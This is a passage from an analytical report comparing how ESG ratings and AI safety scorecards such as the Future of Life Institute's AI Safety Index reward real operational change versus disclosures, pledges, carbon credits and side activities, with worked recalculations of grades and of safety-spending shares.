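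*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) examined 4,679 changes in the MSCI grades of 3,665 American companies between 2013 and 2020. Two years after a rating change, funds with an ESG mandate held 13.1 per cent less of a downgraded company than before, and 17.1 per cent more of an upgraded one. Shares in downgraded companies returned 2.37 per cent less than expected over a year. But neither upgrades nor downgrades had a significant effect on capital spending in the following two years.

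One reason may be that the funds were too small to matter. In September 2020 they owned about 0.03 per cent of the average company, so a 13 per cent cut in their holdings amounted to roughly one in 25,000 of the company's shares. A manager could reasonably ignore that, although the fall in the share price would be harder to ignore.

Total capital spending is also an imprecise measure of substitution, because a firm can change its core operations without changing its total spending. For example, the power company could cancel a new coal boiler and spend the same money on wind turbines. The two studies are therefore good evidence that better grades do not make firms invest more, but much weaker evidence that firms don't change their core operations.

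Berg, Heeb and Kölbel also looked at firms' practices, using MSCI's scores for how well firms manage each kind of issue. Environmental and social scores did not respond to a change of grade, but governance scores improved after downgrades and slipped after upgrades. This seems to conflict with Kotchen and Moon's finding that firms with governance problems add good works in other areas. However, the studies cover different periods, and one looks at responses to MSCI downgrades while the other looks at responses to concerns recorded by KLD. Measurement error may also explain part of the governance result. If a governance score is low one year partly because of such error, it can trigger a downgrade and then rise the next year without any reform.

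### Polluting plants under new owners

The power company's sale of its coal plant left total soot unchanged, assuming the buyer ran the plant as before. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) tested that assumption on real plants and found that it held on average.

In a working-paper version of the study, Duchin and colleagues examined 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. They took pollution figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which industrial plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. They compared each sold plant, before and after the sale, with plants that had not been sold. Pollution at the sold plants did not fall relative to the others, either in total or per unit of production. The new owners did not recycle or treat a larger share of the waste, or make more changes to prevent pollution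 at its source. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 2 to 3 per cent of a standard deviation, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result.

The sellers' ESG ratings still rose, by about 22 per cent of a standard deviation overall and 27 per cent for the environmental part. Sellers talked more about their environmental improvements in conference calls with investors. The Environmental Protection Agency became 4 to 8 percentage points less likely to take enforcement action against them. Duchin and colleagues ran the same tests on sales of non-polluting assets and found none of these effects, which suggests that the effects do not come from selling assets in general.

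The circumstances of the sales also point to relocation. An environmental scandal or fine nearly doubled the chance that a firm would sell a polluting plant, and firms were more likely to sell their most polluting plants. Buyers were 7.9 percentage points more likely than sellers to be private companies and 5.1 points less likely to have an ESG rating. Many buyers were already suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the seller, so the seller may have kept access to the plant's output.

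Duchin and colleagues tested the main innocent explanations and found no support for them. Pollution did not fall at the sellers' remaining plants, as might be expected if firms sold the plants they could not clean to concentrate on those they could. Nor did it fall at the buyers' other plants, so buyers were not cutting back elsewhere. Sales were not associated with openings of new plants, as they might be if sellers put the money into greener ones. Neither sold nor unsold plants showed a meaningful change when examined separately, so the comparison between them was not hiding a similar improvement in both.

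The result is an average, so some buyers may have cleaned up their plants while others ran them harder. The register covers toxic chemicals but not carbon dioxide, so the result may not apply to coal plants' effect on the climate.

The higher ratings may be correct. A firm that has sold a polluting plant is less exposed to fines and clean-up costs, so a rating that measures risk to the company should improve.

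### Buying carbon credits

A carbon credit is a certificate that someone has avoided or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. The seller might run a wind farm or protect a forest. A company that buys a credit and "retires" it, so that nobody can use it again, can count the tonne against its own emissions. Credits are also called carbon offsets, and buying them is also offsetting as this report uses the word.

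Unlike most side activities, a good carbon credit reduces the same harm that the company causes. Whether a credit does this depends mainly on additionality, meaning that the reduction would not have happened without the sale of the credits. Suppose a power company emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and buys credits for 30 tonnes from a wind farm developer. If the developer could build the farm only because of the income from credits, total emissions are 30 tonnes lower than they would have been without it. If the developer would have built the farm anyway, the purchase doesn't change total emissions, yet the company still claims net emissions of 70 tonnes.

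Nobody can observe what would have happened without the sale, so additionality is always an estimate. Specialist agencies that rate credits assess additionality, whether the developer measured the reduction properly, whether the emissions moved elsewhere (as when loggers leave a protected forest and cut down another), and whether the reduction will last.

*Carbon Offsets* (Kim, Li and Wu, 2025) expresses the problem in two formulas. Let *e* be what a company would emit without effort to cut emissions, *a* the amount it cuts from its own emissions, *o* the number of credits it buys and *q* their quality, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (fully effective).

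- Emissions as outsiders perceive them: e − a − o
- True emissions after counting the credits: e − a − q × o

If a company emits 100 tonnes, makes no cuts and buys credits for 30 tonnes, but only 10% of the credited reductions are real, outsiders perceive net emissions of 70 tonnes when the true figure is 97. Kim and colleagues confirmed in interviews with Sustainalytics that its ESG ratings do not examine companies' claims about credits beyond what is public. Companies seldom disclose which credits they bought, even where reporting rules require the total.

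Kim and colleagues identified buyers of carbon credits from the records of the four main registries, where buyers retire them. From 2005 to 2023, 1,389 listed companies worldwide used credits from 1,854 projects. About 97 per cent of those projects either had no rating from BeZero, a large agency that rates carbon projects, or were rated below BBB, its grade for moderate quality. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because BeZero had not assessed most projects and was more likely to assess large ones. But unrated credits sold for about as little as the worst-rated ones.

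Companies had a financial incentive to buy carbon credits instead of cutting their own emissions. About 70 per cent of the credits they retired cost less than $4 a tonne. Cutting a tonne of their own emissions cost $159 on average, roughly forty times the price of the average credit.

Financial firms have small direct emissions, meaning those from sources they own or control, and bought nearly enough credits to cover them all. Oil, gas and utility companies, the heaviest polluters, covered almost none of theirs.

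Kim and colleagues then used a change in Sustainalytics' scoring method at the end of 2018 to see how ratings affect these choices. The new method moved the average company about 20 percentile places up or down within its industry, even though the companies themselves had not changed. The new ranks depended more on emissions per dollar of sales, so a company that dropped had a new reason to make its emissions look smaller. The researchers compared companies that dropped with companies that did not, before and after the change.

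Companies whose ratings dropped retired extra carbon credits equal, on average, to about a quarter of their 2018 direct emissions. The response varied widely between groups.

| Companies that dropped in the ranking | Extra credits, as a share of 2018 direct emissions | Their own emissions |
|---|---|---|
| High cost of cutting their own emissions | 41 to 57% | No clear fall |
| Low cost of cutting their own emissions | No clear increase | Fell |
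| No climate oversight by the board or in managers' pay | 16 to 18% | No clear fall |
| Fossil fuel and industrial companies | No clear increase | Fell |

Companies without climate oversight bought more credits but were no more likely to choose rated ones. Companies with oversight did not buy more, but those that used credits shifted towards rated ones. Fossil fuel and industrial companies also shifted towards rated credits.

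The purchases seem to have worked. Companies that fell in the rankings and then used unrated credits regained both their rank and their institutional shareholders, as did companies that made large cuts in their own emissions. Companies that did neither stayed down in the rankings for at least three years. Kim and colleagues estimate that this strategy would cost an average company without a board committee on ESG about $43,000, based on offsetting 18 per cent of its 18,347 tonnes of emissions at $13 a tonne. At $4.20 a tonne, the average price across the projects in their data, it would cost about $14,000.

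Of all these studies, this one comes closest to observing offsetting directly, because the downgrade came from outside the companies and their responses are on record. The evidence that buying credits restored a company's rank is weaker. Sustainalytics' change of method determined which companies dropped, but the companies chose whether to buy credits. Those that did may also have published climate plans or sought the rater's favour, which could have restored their rank. The tonnages are also small. For the average company without a committee, 18 per cent of direct emissions is about 3,300 tonnes, which a large coal plant can emit in a few hours.

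### Evidence that some firms do change

The heavy emitters in the same study are the best counterexample. They had the most to hide, but after a downgrade they cut their direct emissions instead of buying more credits. This would be expected if heavy emitters still have cheap cuts available and a bank with a few offices does not. It also suggests that offsetting is most common where it does the least damage.

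A company's direct emissions fall whether it closes a plant, fits it with better equipment or sells it, so the fall alone does not show which it did. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have sold assets or shifted emissions to their suppliers, and the record of plant sales makes that a serious possibility.

Negative news may push firms to improve more than a poor rating does. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel contrast their result with work by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, who found in an international sample that firms improved their environmental and social practices after negative news about them, with large effects on environmental practices. The samples and methods differ, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A news story also identifies a particular harm that a manager can fix, while a manager responding to a letter grade can choose cheaper things to improve.

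Bams and van der Kroft make the most direct case against treating policies and targets as window dressing. They accept that ratings mostly reward aspirations, but argue that a firm that means to change has to start by writing plans, and that investors who buy its shares at that stage may help it carry them out. They classed investors as sustainable if they had signed the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, then tracked what happened after these investors bought shares in companies "in transition".

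When signatories' share of a company's institutional ownership was one standard deviation (12.5 percentage points) higher, the company's cost of equity (the return that shareholders require) was later 0.27 percentage points lower. The company also obtained 15.6 per cent more patents, and 7.1 per cent more patents on technology to limit climate change. In heavily polluting industries, the cost of equity fell further and companies shifted their patenting towards climate technology. Companies that already performed well showed no such effects, and neither did those that performed poorly and had few aspirations.

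Companies' aspirations also predicted better performance later, most clearly for green investment and more weakly for direct emissions. For labour practices, business ethics and privacy, Bams and van der Kroft found little sign that companies had followed through.

This evidence helps correct the findings of studies that stop after two years. If the power company adopts a plan to close its coal plant in eight years, a two-year study will find a better score and the same amount of soot, and will wrongly count the plan as empty.

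It does not show substitution. Bams and van der Kroft classed 74 per cent of companies as in transition, including every company between the 20th and 80th percentiles for performance in its industry, whether or not it was improving. Many of their performance measures adjust for company size, so a company could do better on them while its total pollution grew. Patents show that a company has spent money on research, but the power company's wind research centre could also produce patents while the coal plant ran as before.

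Only aspirations from the previous four years predicted current performance, and the most recent ones predicted it best. This timing is also puzzling. If plans took many years to produce results, older ones should predict performance better, because companies have had longer to carry them out. Bams and van der Kroft conclude that companies have only recently begun to deliver on their aspirations. Another possible explanation is that companies tend to announce what they have already started.

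Additionality is a problem here as well. Signatories choose which companies to buy, and they may pick ones that would have improved anyway. Bams and van der Kroft reduce this problem by looking at ownership in earlier years, but they do not remove it, because investors can anticipate improvements.

### Signs of offsetting, relocation and substitution

An outsider with public data can look for the following signs. None is proof by itself, and a company may show several at once.

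- **Offsetting:** The score rises soon after a scandal, a downgrade or a change in the rater's weights. The gains come from new policies, donations, cheap credits or categories unrelated to the problem. The company burns as much coal as before, and its emissions before credits do not fall.
- **Relocation:** The company's own figures drop suddenly on the date of a sale or an outsourcing deal. The plant stays open, its releases do not fall, and the new owner is a private company or an existing business partner that raters do not cover.
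- **Substitution:** The company closes, shrinks or replaces the harmful operation, usually over years and at visible cost. Total harm falls even after counting the plants it has sold and the competitors that filled the gap in supply. If only the harm per unit falls, the company has added a safeguard instead.

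## Sorting what an AI safety scorecard rewards

A developer can raise its safety grade by offsetting only if the graders give credit for something other than its core operation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the indicators, evidence and a grade for each part of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), so the Index is a good place to check how much of that credit is available.

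The July 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using the companies' own documents, news reports, outside test results and a survey that five of the nine answered.

Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies. The indicators fall into six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and each reviewer gave each company a single letter grade for a whole domain, although not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute set no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decided how far, say, good privacy settings made up for a serious accident. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades into a domain score. The Index's overall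 score is the arithmetic mean of the six domain scores, weighted equally.

### A rule for sorting the indicators

One way to sort the indicators is by what a developer would have to do to score better on each. Under the institute's definitions, these actions fall into four categories.

- **Conduct of the core operation (16 indicators).** The developer would have to change how it trains, tests, releases, monitors or sells its models, or how the models behave. Five indicators cover testing: tests for dangerous abilities, controlled trials of whether a model helps people do harm, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. Nine cover current harms: four sets of safety benchmarks, protection against customers retraining a model to remove its safeguards, watermarks on AI-generated content, user privacy,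 major incidents and military use. The other two cover the monitoring of models inside the company and the treatment of employees who raise concerns.
- **Side activities (3).** The developer would have to do or fund something beside its models. These indicators cover published safety research, support for outside researchers and engagement with proposed safety laws.
- **Disclosure (8).** The developer would have to publish or report more. It could describe its testing methods, publish its whistleblowing policy, or release its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and its specification of how models should behave. It could also report to the G7's AI process, answer the institute's survey, report serious incidents, or have its leaders speak publicly about extreme risks.
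- **Pledges (10).** The developer would have to adopt, sign or improve a written commitment. Four of these indicators cover the parts of a safety framework. The others cover the company's strategy for existential risks, its legal structure, the quality of its whistleblowing policy, the EU's code of practice for AI models, the safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

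| Domain | Conduct | Side activities | Disclosure | Pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Current harms | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Governance and accountability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Information sharing | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Share of overall score, if a domain's indicators count equally | 39% | 10% | 17% | 34% |

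A developer could therefore improve on 21 of the 37 indicators without changing its core operation. Eighteen of those 21 concern disclosure or pledges, so the Index offers more ways to improve through these than through good works.

The percentages assume that reviewers gave every indicator in a domain the same weight, though they were not required to. An indicator then counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. Support for outside researchers, one of four indicators in its domain, makes up 4.2 per cent of the overall score, while a company's record of major safety incidents, one of nine in its domain, makes up 1.9 per cent.

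### Doubtful cases

The five testing indicators are the largest group whose classification is doubtful. They belong with conduct because they require a developer to do something with the model it is about to release, but a test improves safety only if the developer acts on the result.

Published safety research could be sorted the other way, since a company may use it as a safeguard on its next model. But the definition is about whether companies publish such research, and a company can publish a method it never uses.

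"Risk treatment", one of the four safety framework indicators, is supposed to measure whether companies implement protective measures, but the evidence that reviewers received on it came largely from the frameworks themselves. A company could therefore probably improve its grade by writing a better document. A company's legal structure also exists on paper, but the institute looks for enforceable commitments in it, which could constrain what the company does. The indicator on employees who raise concerns covers how a company actually treats its staff, which is only indirectly related to how it handles its models.

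Excluding the testing indicators and the one on employees would reduce the number of conduct indicators from 16 to 10. Counting published research, risk treatment and legal structure as conduct would instead raise it to 19. Conduct therefore accounts for at most about half of the indicators.

The conduct indicators also cover very different harms. Better privacy settings do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, but a reviewer grading a domain as a whole could let a good practice offset an unrelated failure.

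Reviewers also cannot observe most conduct directly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. For example, the evidence on dangerous-capability tests comes from documents that companies publish with their models. DeepSeek and Mistral mentioned no such tests in theirs, and both got an F for risk assessment. A company that tested carefully and published nothing could get the same grade. The four benchmarks are a partial exception because outsiders run them, though whether they measure safety or general ability is a separate question. No benchmark results were available for Meta's newest model, Muse Spark.

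### The pace and scale of capability work

None of the 37 definitions mentions how much computing power a developer uses, how many training runs it starts, how fast its models improve or how often it releases them. The survey includes questions about safety teams, but no indicator compares them with capability teams.

A few indicators come close, including one on tests for dangerous abilities. Some of these tests check whether a model could speed up AI research itself. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic checked whether the pace of improvement in its models' abilities had doubled, and found no sustained increase of that size. But the indicator measures whether a company runs and describes such tests, so a faster pace would not in itself lower the score.

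The indicator for the superintelligence statement concerns a company's opinion about what the industry should do. A developer could sign the statement and start a larger training run the next day. The record of major incidents might reflect scale indirectly, since more models used by more people will probably cause more accidents.

The institute considers ability when choosing which companies to include in the Index, but not when scoring them. To select them, it consulted the rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as of 11 April 2026, and also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models.

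If a developer doubled its number of training runs and tested every new model as carefully as the old ones, reviewers following the definitions would have no reason to change its grade on any indicator until something went wrong. MSCI's intensity measures also miss this kind of growth.

The omission may be reasonable. Developers disclose little about their training runs, and the institute chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. People also disagree about whether faster capability work is harmful. Reviewers could still consider pace when grading, and several did, describing Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Any effect of pace on the grades came through individual reviewers' judgement, and an outsider cannot tell how large it was.

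### Credit for research in the existential safety domain

The existential safety domain covers how well companies are preparing for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. It is the most directly concerned with where capability work is heading of all the domains, and half of its indicators cover side activities, namely published safety research and support for outside researchers.

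It is also the domain with the worst grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies got an F. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in the previous edition, from December 2025.

According to the institute, even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". It says they scored above the rest only because they had done more research in related fields and given more support to outside researchers. If that is right, those activities account for the whole difference between an F and their actual grades. On the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, Anthropic's and OpenAI's D+ grades are worth 1.3 points each and Google DeepMind's D is worth 1.0. Because the overall score averages six domains, these grades add about 0.22 points to the overall scores of Anthropic and OpenAI and 0.17 to Google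 DeepMind's. Without those points, Google DeepMind would drop from 2.01 to about 1.84, below the 2.0 needed for a C. The order of the three companies would stay the same.

The closest thing to offsetting in the Index is that the leading companies got some credit for research even though reviewers thought the companies were racing ahead without a credible plan.

The word "only" is probably too strong. Among the constructive attempts in this domain, the institute also lists Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which screen users' prompts and the model's answers, and Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its models. The classifiers are a safeguard on the core, while the commitments are a pledge. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risks "sensible but entirely inadequate", which suggests the company got a little credit for the plan too.

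Research may also deserve credit. If nobody yet knows how to control a system more capable than its makers, finding out may be among the most useful things a developer can do. The case for crediting a power company's wind research centre is weaker, because the company already knows how to stop burning coal. But one reviewer doubted that the main line of research, which studies what happens inside a model, could serve as a company's primary safety strategy, partly because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

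### Recalculating the grades

Averaging the published letter grades approximately reproduces the overall scores. Anthropic's six grades are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, for an average of 2.55.

The table does the same for every company. It also compares risk assessment and current harms, where 14 of the 15 indicators concern conduct, with safety frameworks and information sharing, where 13 of the 14 concern disclosure or pledges.

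| Company | Published score | Average of its six letters | Risk assessment and current harms | Safety frameworks and information sharing | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.50 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 2.35 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
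| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0 |

For all nine companies, the published score is 0.06 to 0.31 points higher than the average of the letter grades. This is probably because the institute averages exact domain scores but rounds each one down when it prints a letter. If three reviewers give a company B-, B- and C+, the domain score is 2.57, but it is printed as a C+, which is worth 2.3. Rounding to the nearest letter would probably have made some of the nine averages too high and others too low.

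The overall letter grades fit this explanation. Anthropic's score of 2.66 appears as a C+, although it is 0.04 short of a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the results table, although the institute's text once gives it as a C+. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter grade, six of the nine companies would get a higher overall grade.

Six companies did better on documents than on conduct, three did equally well on both, and none did worse. The gap is largest for xAI, at 0.65 points. If its document grades were as low as its conduct grades, its overall score would fall by about 0.22. The same change would lower Anthropic's score by about 0.17. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to rounding. Ranking the companies on the two conduct domains alone would give the same order as the published scores, apart from some ties, so documents raise several companies' scores without changing who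 is ahead.

A company could still improve its score somewhat by disclosing more. Raising a company's information sharing grade from a D to a B adds 2 points to that domain and 0.33 to the overall score. For xAI, which has a D, the overall score would rise from 0.65 to 0.98, moving it from an F to a D- and from seventh place to fifth. xAI would not have to change its models, because no indicator in that domain concerns conduct. To gain as much from the current harms domain, it would have to raise its grade there from an F to a C.

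The choice of formula matters less for the leading companies than it did for the power company with its research centre. A geometric mean of the letter grades gives Anthropic 2.45, OpenAI 2.05 and Google DeepMind 1.87, close to their ordinary averages, because their grades are fairly even. The other six companies would get 0, since each has at least one F. The minimum rule would change the leaders' scores more, putting Anthropic and OpenAI level at 1.3 and Google DeepMind at 1.0. All three could then raise their scores only by doing better on existential safety.

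### Evidence against a finding of offsetting

The grades for current harms are good evidence that reviewers did not just add up points. xAI's model matched or beat Google DeepMind's average score on all four sets of benchmarks. Both scored 0.87 on Stanford's test of harmful outputs, 0.77 on its test of whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies, and 0.57 on the trustworthiness test TrustLLM. On the fourth set, from the Center for AI Safety, xAI scored 47.1 and Google DeepMind scored 57.7, where lower is better.

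Yet Google DeepMind got a C for current harms and xAI got an F. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to mass-produce sexual images, including images of children. The companies differed in other ways too. For example, Google DeepMind watermarks its output, while the institute found no watermarks at xAI. But good test results did not make up for a serious failure. The reviewers' discretion worked much like a cap on the grades of companies with an unresolved severe controversy.

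Reviewers also marked companies down when their conduct did not match their policies. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but Meta got a D+ for governance, partly because it was enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", even though it had drawn limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Companies earned little credit for signing commitments written by others. DeepSeek and Mistral had signed general safety commitments but had not published their own frameworks, and both got an F for safety frameworks.

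New documents did not reliably raise grades either. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all issued new versions of their safety frameworks in April 2026, but only Meta's overall grade was higher in July than in December. The other two companies' grades did not change, possibly because reviewers objected that they had weakened their pledges to pause. At Sustainalytics, by contrast, scores for having policies rose within a month of a change in weights. The comparison is imperfect because, between the two editions, the institute added a reviewer and two indicators of conduct, one on major incidents and one on military use.

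Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already stressed a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices.

The institute also grades against absolute standards, whereas MSCI compares companies with their industry peers. Under absolute standards, a fault that all the companies share still lowers every grade, which is why all nine can do badly on existential safety at once.

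No company scored above a C+ overall, which shows the panel was strict. But this is weak evidence about offsetting, because a low score can still include credit for side activities. Each of the top three companies did best in information sharing and worst in existential safety, and when the domains are averaged, the higher grade makes up for the lower one.

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and lets each reviewer choose the weights, so outsiders can't work out how much a good grade in one domain, such as research, offsets a bad grade in another, such as incidents. A reviewer's general opinion of a company may also affect its grades in several domains, as Berg and colleagues found with ESG raters. If so, the close match between the rankings on conduct and on documents may partly reflect reputation.

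A single edition of the Index can show that a company earned credit for side activities, but not whether it did them instead of changing its training or releases.

### SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe its approach in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from established risk management principles. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

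Stelling and colleagues assess what the frameworks commit each company to do, so by the sorting rule above, their ratings measure pledges. Whatever the weights on the 65 criteria, a company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it could score very well. This limit comes from the subject of the ratings and is not a mistake. The ratings are useful because new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account, but someone else has to check whether a highly rated company kept its promises.

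The same company would gain less in the Index, where safety frameworks are one domain of six. Going from an F to an A in that domain would add 0.67 points to the overall score. The two scorecards are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain, though its own reviewers do the grading. If SaferAI's criteria omit something important about the frameworks, the Index probably omits it too.

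AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It therefore assesses conduct more directly than a rating of published frameworks can. But the institute mainly uses the project's list of technical safety research, which it counts toward an indicator of side activity.

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but according to the institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025. Its judgements predate the models that the July Index covers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the frameworks that three of the leading companies issued in April 2026. Age is a bigger problem for a scorecard of conduct than for one of documents, because every new model brings new decisions about training, testing and release, while a framework stays the same until the company revises it.

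## Comparing what developers spend on safety and on capability

None of the Index's indicators measures how much capability work a company does. An outsider could try to fill that gap by dividing what a developer spends on safety by some larger total, such as everything it spends on research, but developers publish almost none of the figures needed. Safety's share of spending can also appear to fall under one method of calculation and rise under another.

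### Four choices that determine the answer

The share of a developer's resources that goes to safety may look very different depending on whether it is measured in money, staff or computing. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.15 billion on personnel, out of operating expenses of about $17 billion. Suppose a tenth of its staff worked on safety, at the average cost per employee. They would cost $315 million, or 1.9 per cent of operating expenses. If they also used a tenth of the computing, safety would account for about $1.2 billion, or 7.1 per cent. A headcount would give 10 per cent in both cases, although a safety team without computing can run few large experiments.

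Computing can be measured in calculations as well as in dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer calculations. Much safety research consists of experiments, so safety's share of computing would probably be smaller in calculations than in dollars.

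The definition of safety work can matter even more than the unit. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, from about 2023, names six teams that were working on such risks: Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety. Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend, and interpretability researchers study what happens inside them. Few people would object to counting either as safety work. Security staff stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, but they also protect the company's most valuable asset. Trust & Safety staff deal with abusive customers, which any large internet company needs people to do. Anthropic added that specialists outside the six teams led some of the work, so a count by team could also be too low.

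Here is how the share could change at a hypothetical developer with 1,000 staff.

| What counts as safety work | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 30 | 3% |
| The above, plus tests for dangerous abilities | 45 | 4.5% |
| The above, plus security and trust and safety | 130 | 13% |
| The above, plus training models to follow instructions | 180 | 18% |

All four are defensible, but a developer that used the top row one year and the bottom row the next would appear to have increased its safety work sixfold. Readers could more easily tell offsetting from reduced risk if developers separated spending on side activities, such as grants to universities, from spending on safeguards for their own models. Even spending on safeguards can rise without any improvement in protection, because a filter that screens every request costs more to run as customers send more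 requests.

Safety spending as a share of a company's total can rise or fall depending on which total is used. Suppose Anthropic's safety spending rose tenfold, from $50 million in the first half of 2025 to $500 million in the first half of 2026. Those two amounts are invented. The totals in the table are Anthropic's actual figures, taken from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), except for the 2025 operating loss, which is from Franzen. Operating expenses here are revenue plus the operating loss.

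| Denominator | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | falls from 4.3% to 3.1% |
| Operating expenses | $3.30bn | $16.98bn | rises from 1.5% to 2.9% |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | rises from 2.1% to 5.6% |

None of these is ideal, because they all include the cost or the proceeds of serving customers. Total research and development is a closer measure of capability spending, as long as it includes experiments as well as the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with 9.6 per cent going to final training runs. If OpenAI had spent $100 million of that on safety, it would have been 2 per cent of the total but 21 per cent of the amount spent on final training runs.

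Finally, the safety and capability figures have to cover the same period. Anthropic's computing expenses nearly quadrupled in a year, so dividing a safety budget from early 2025 by the computing bill for early 2026 would give about a quarter of the true share. Long-term contracts cause a similar problem. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That total would dwarf any annual safety budget, but Anthropic will pay it over many years.

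### What the developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on how many people worked on their safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams but did not give numbers. Z.ai answered "10+". Ten people would be 2 per cent of a company of 500, but the plus sign means the true share could be higher.

The three companies may have had innocent reasons for not publishing a headcount. Someone who builds monitoring tools inside a product team is hard to count, and readers might compare the number with those of rivals that use other definitions. But the companies must know roughly how many people work in the teams they described, and could have given that number with a note on its limits.

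Companies usually disclose more when they list on the stock market than when they answer a survey. Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that American regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. According to Franzen's account, the company spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year, in addition to computing and personnel costs, which leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else. It made an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, so it does not show what Anthropic spent on research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September.

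Franzen, Nolan and EconoTimes give no separate figure for safety spending or for research and development as a whole. A note to the accounts might contain more detail. The main expense lines are grouped by what Anthropic bought, such as computing or labour, so a single line for computing can cover a training run, a safety experiment and a customer's request. Those lines therefore don't show how much went to safety, or the total for research and development, which would be the best figure to compare it with.

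Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company on its cover page as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law also requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect.

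Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic's disclosures on this duty describe "effort rather than results". The same objection would apply to a safety budget. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, does list some results. For example, security researchers used the company's model Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. That is a benefit of a capable model, but outsiders can't tell from it how likely Claude is to cause harm.

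Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is weak evidence about its actual spending, because companies have reason to sound thrifty to investors and generous to regulators.

### Estimates from outside

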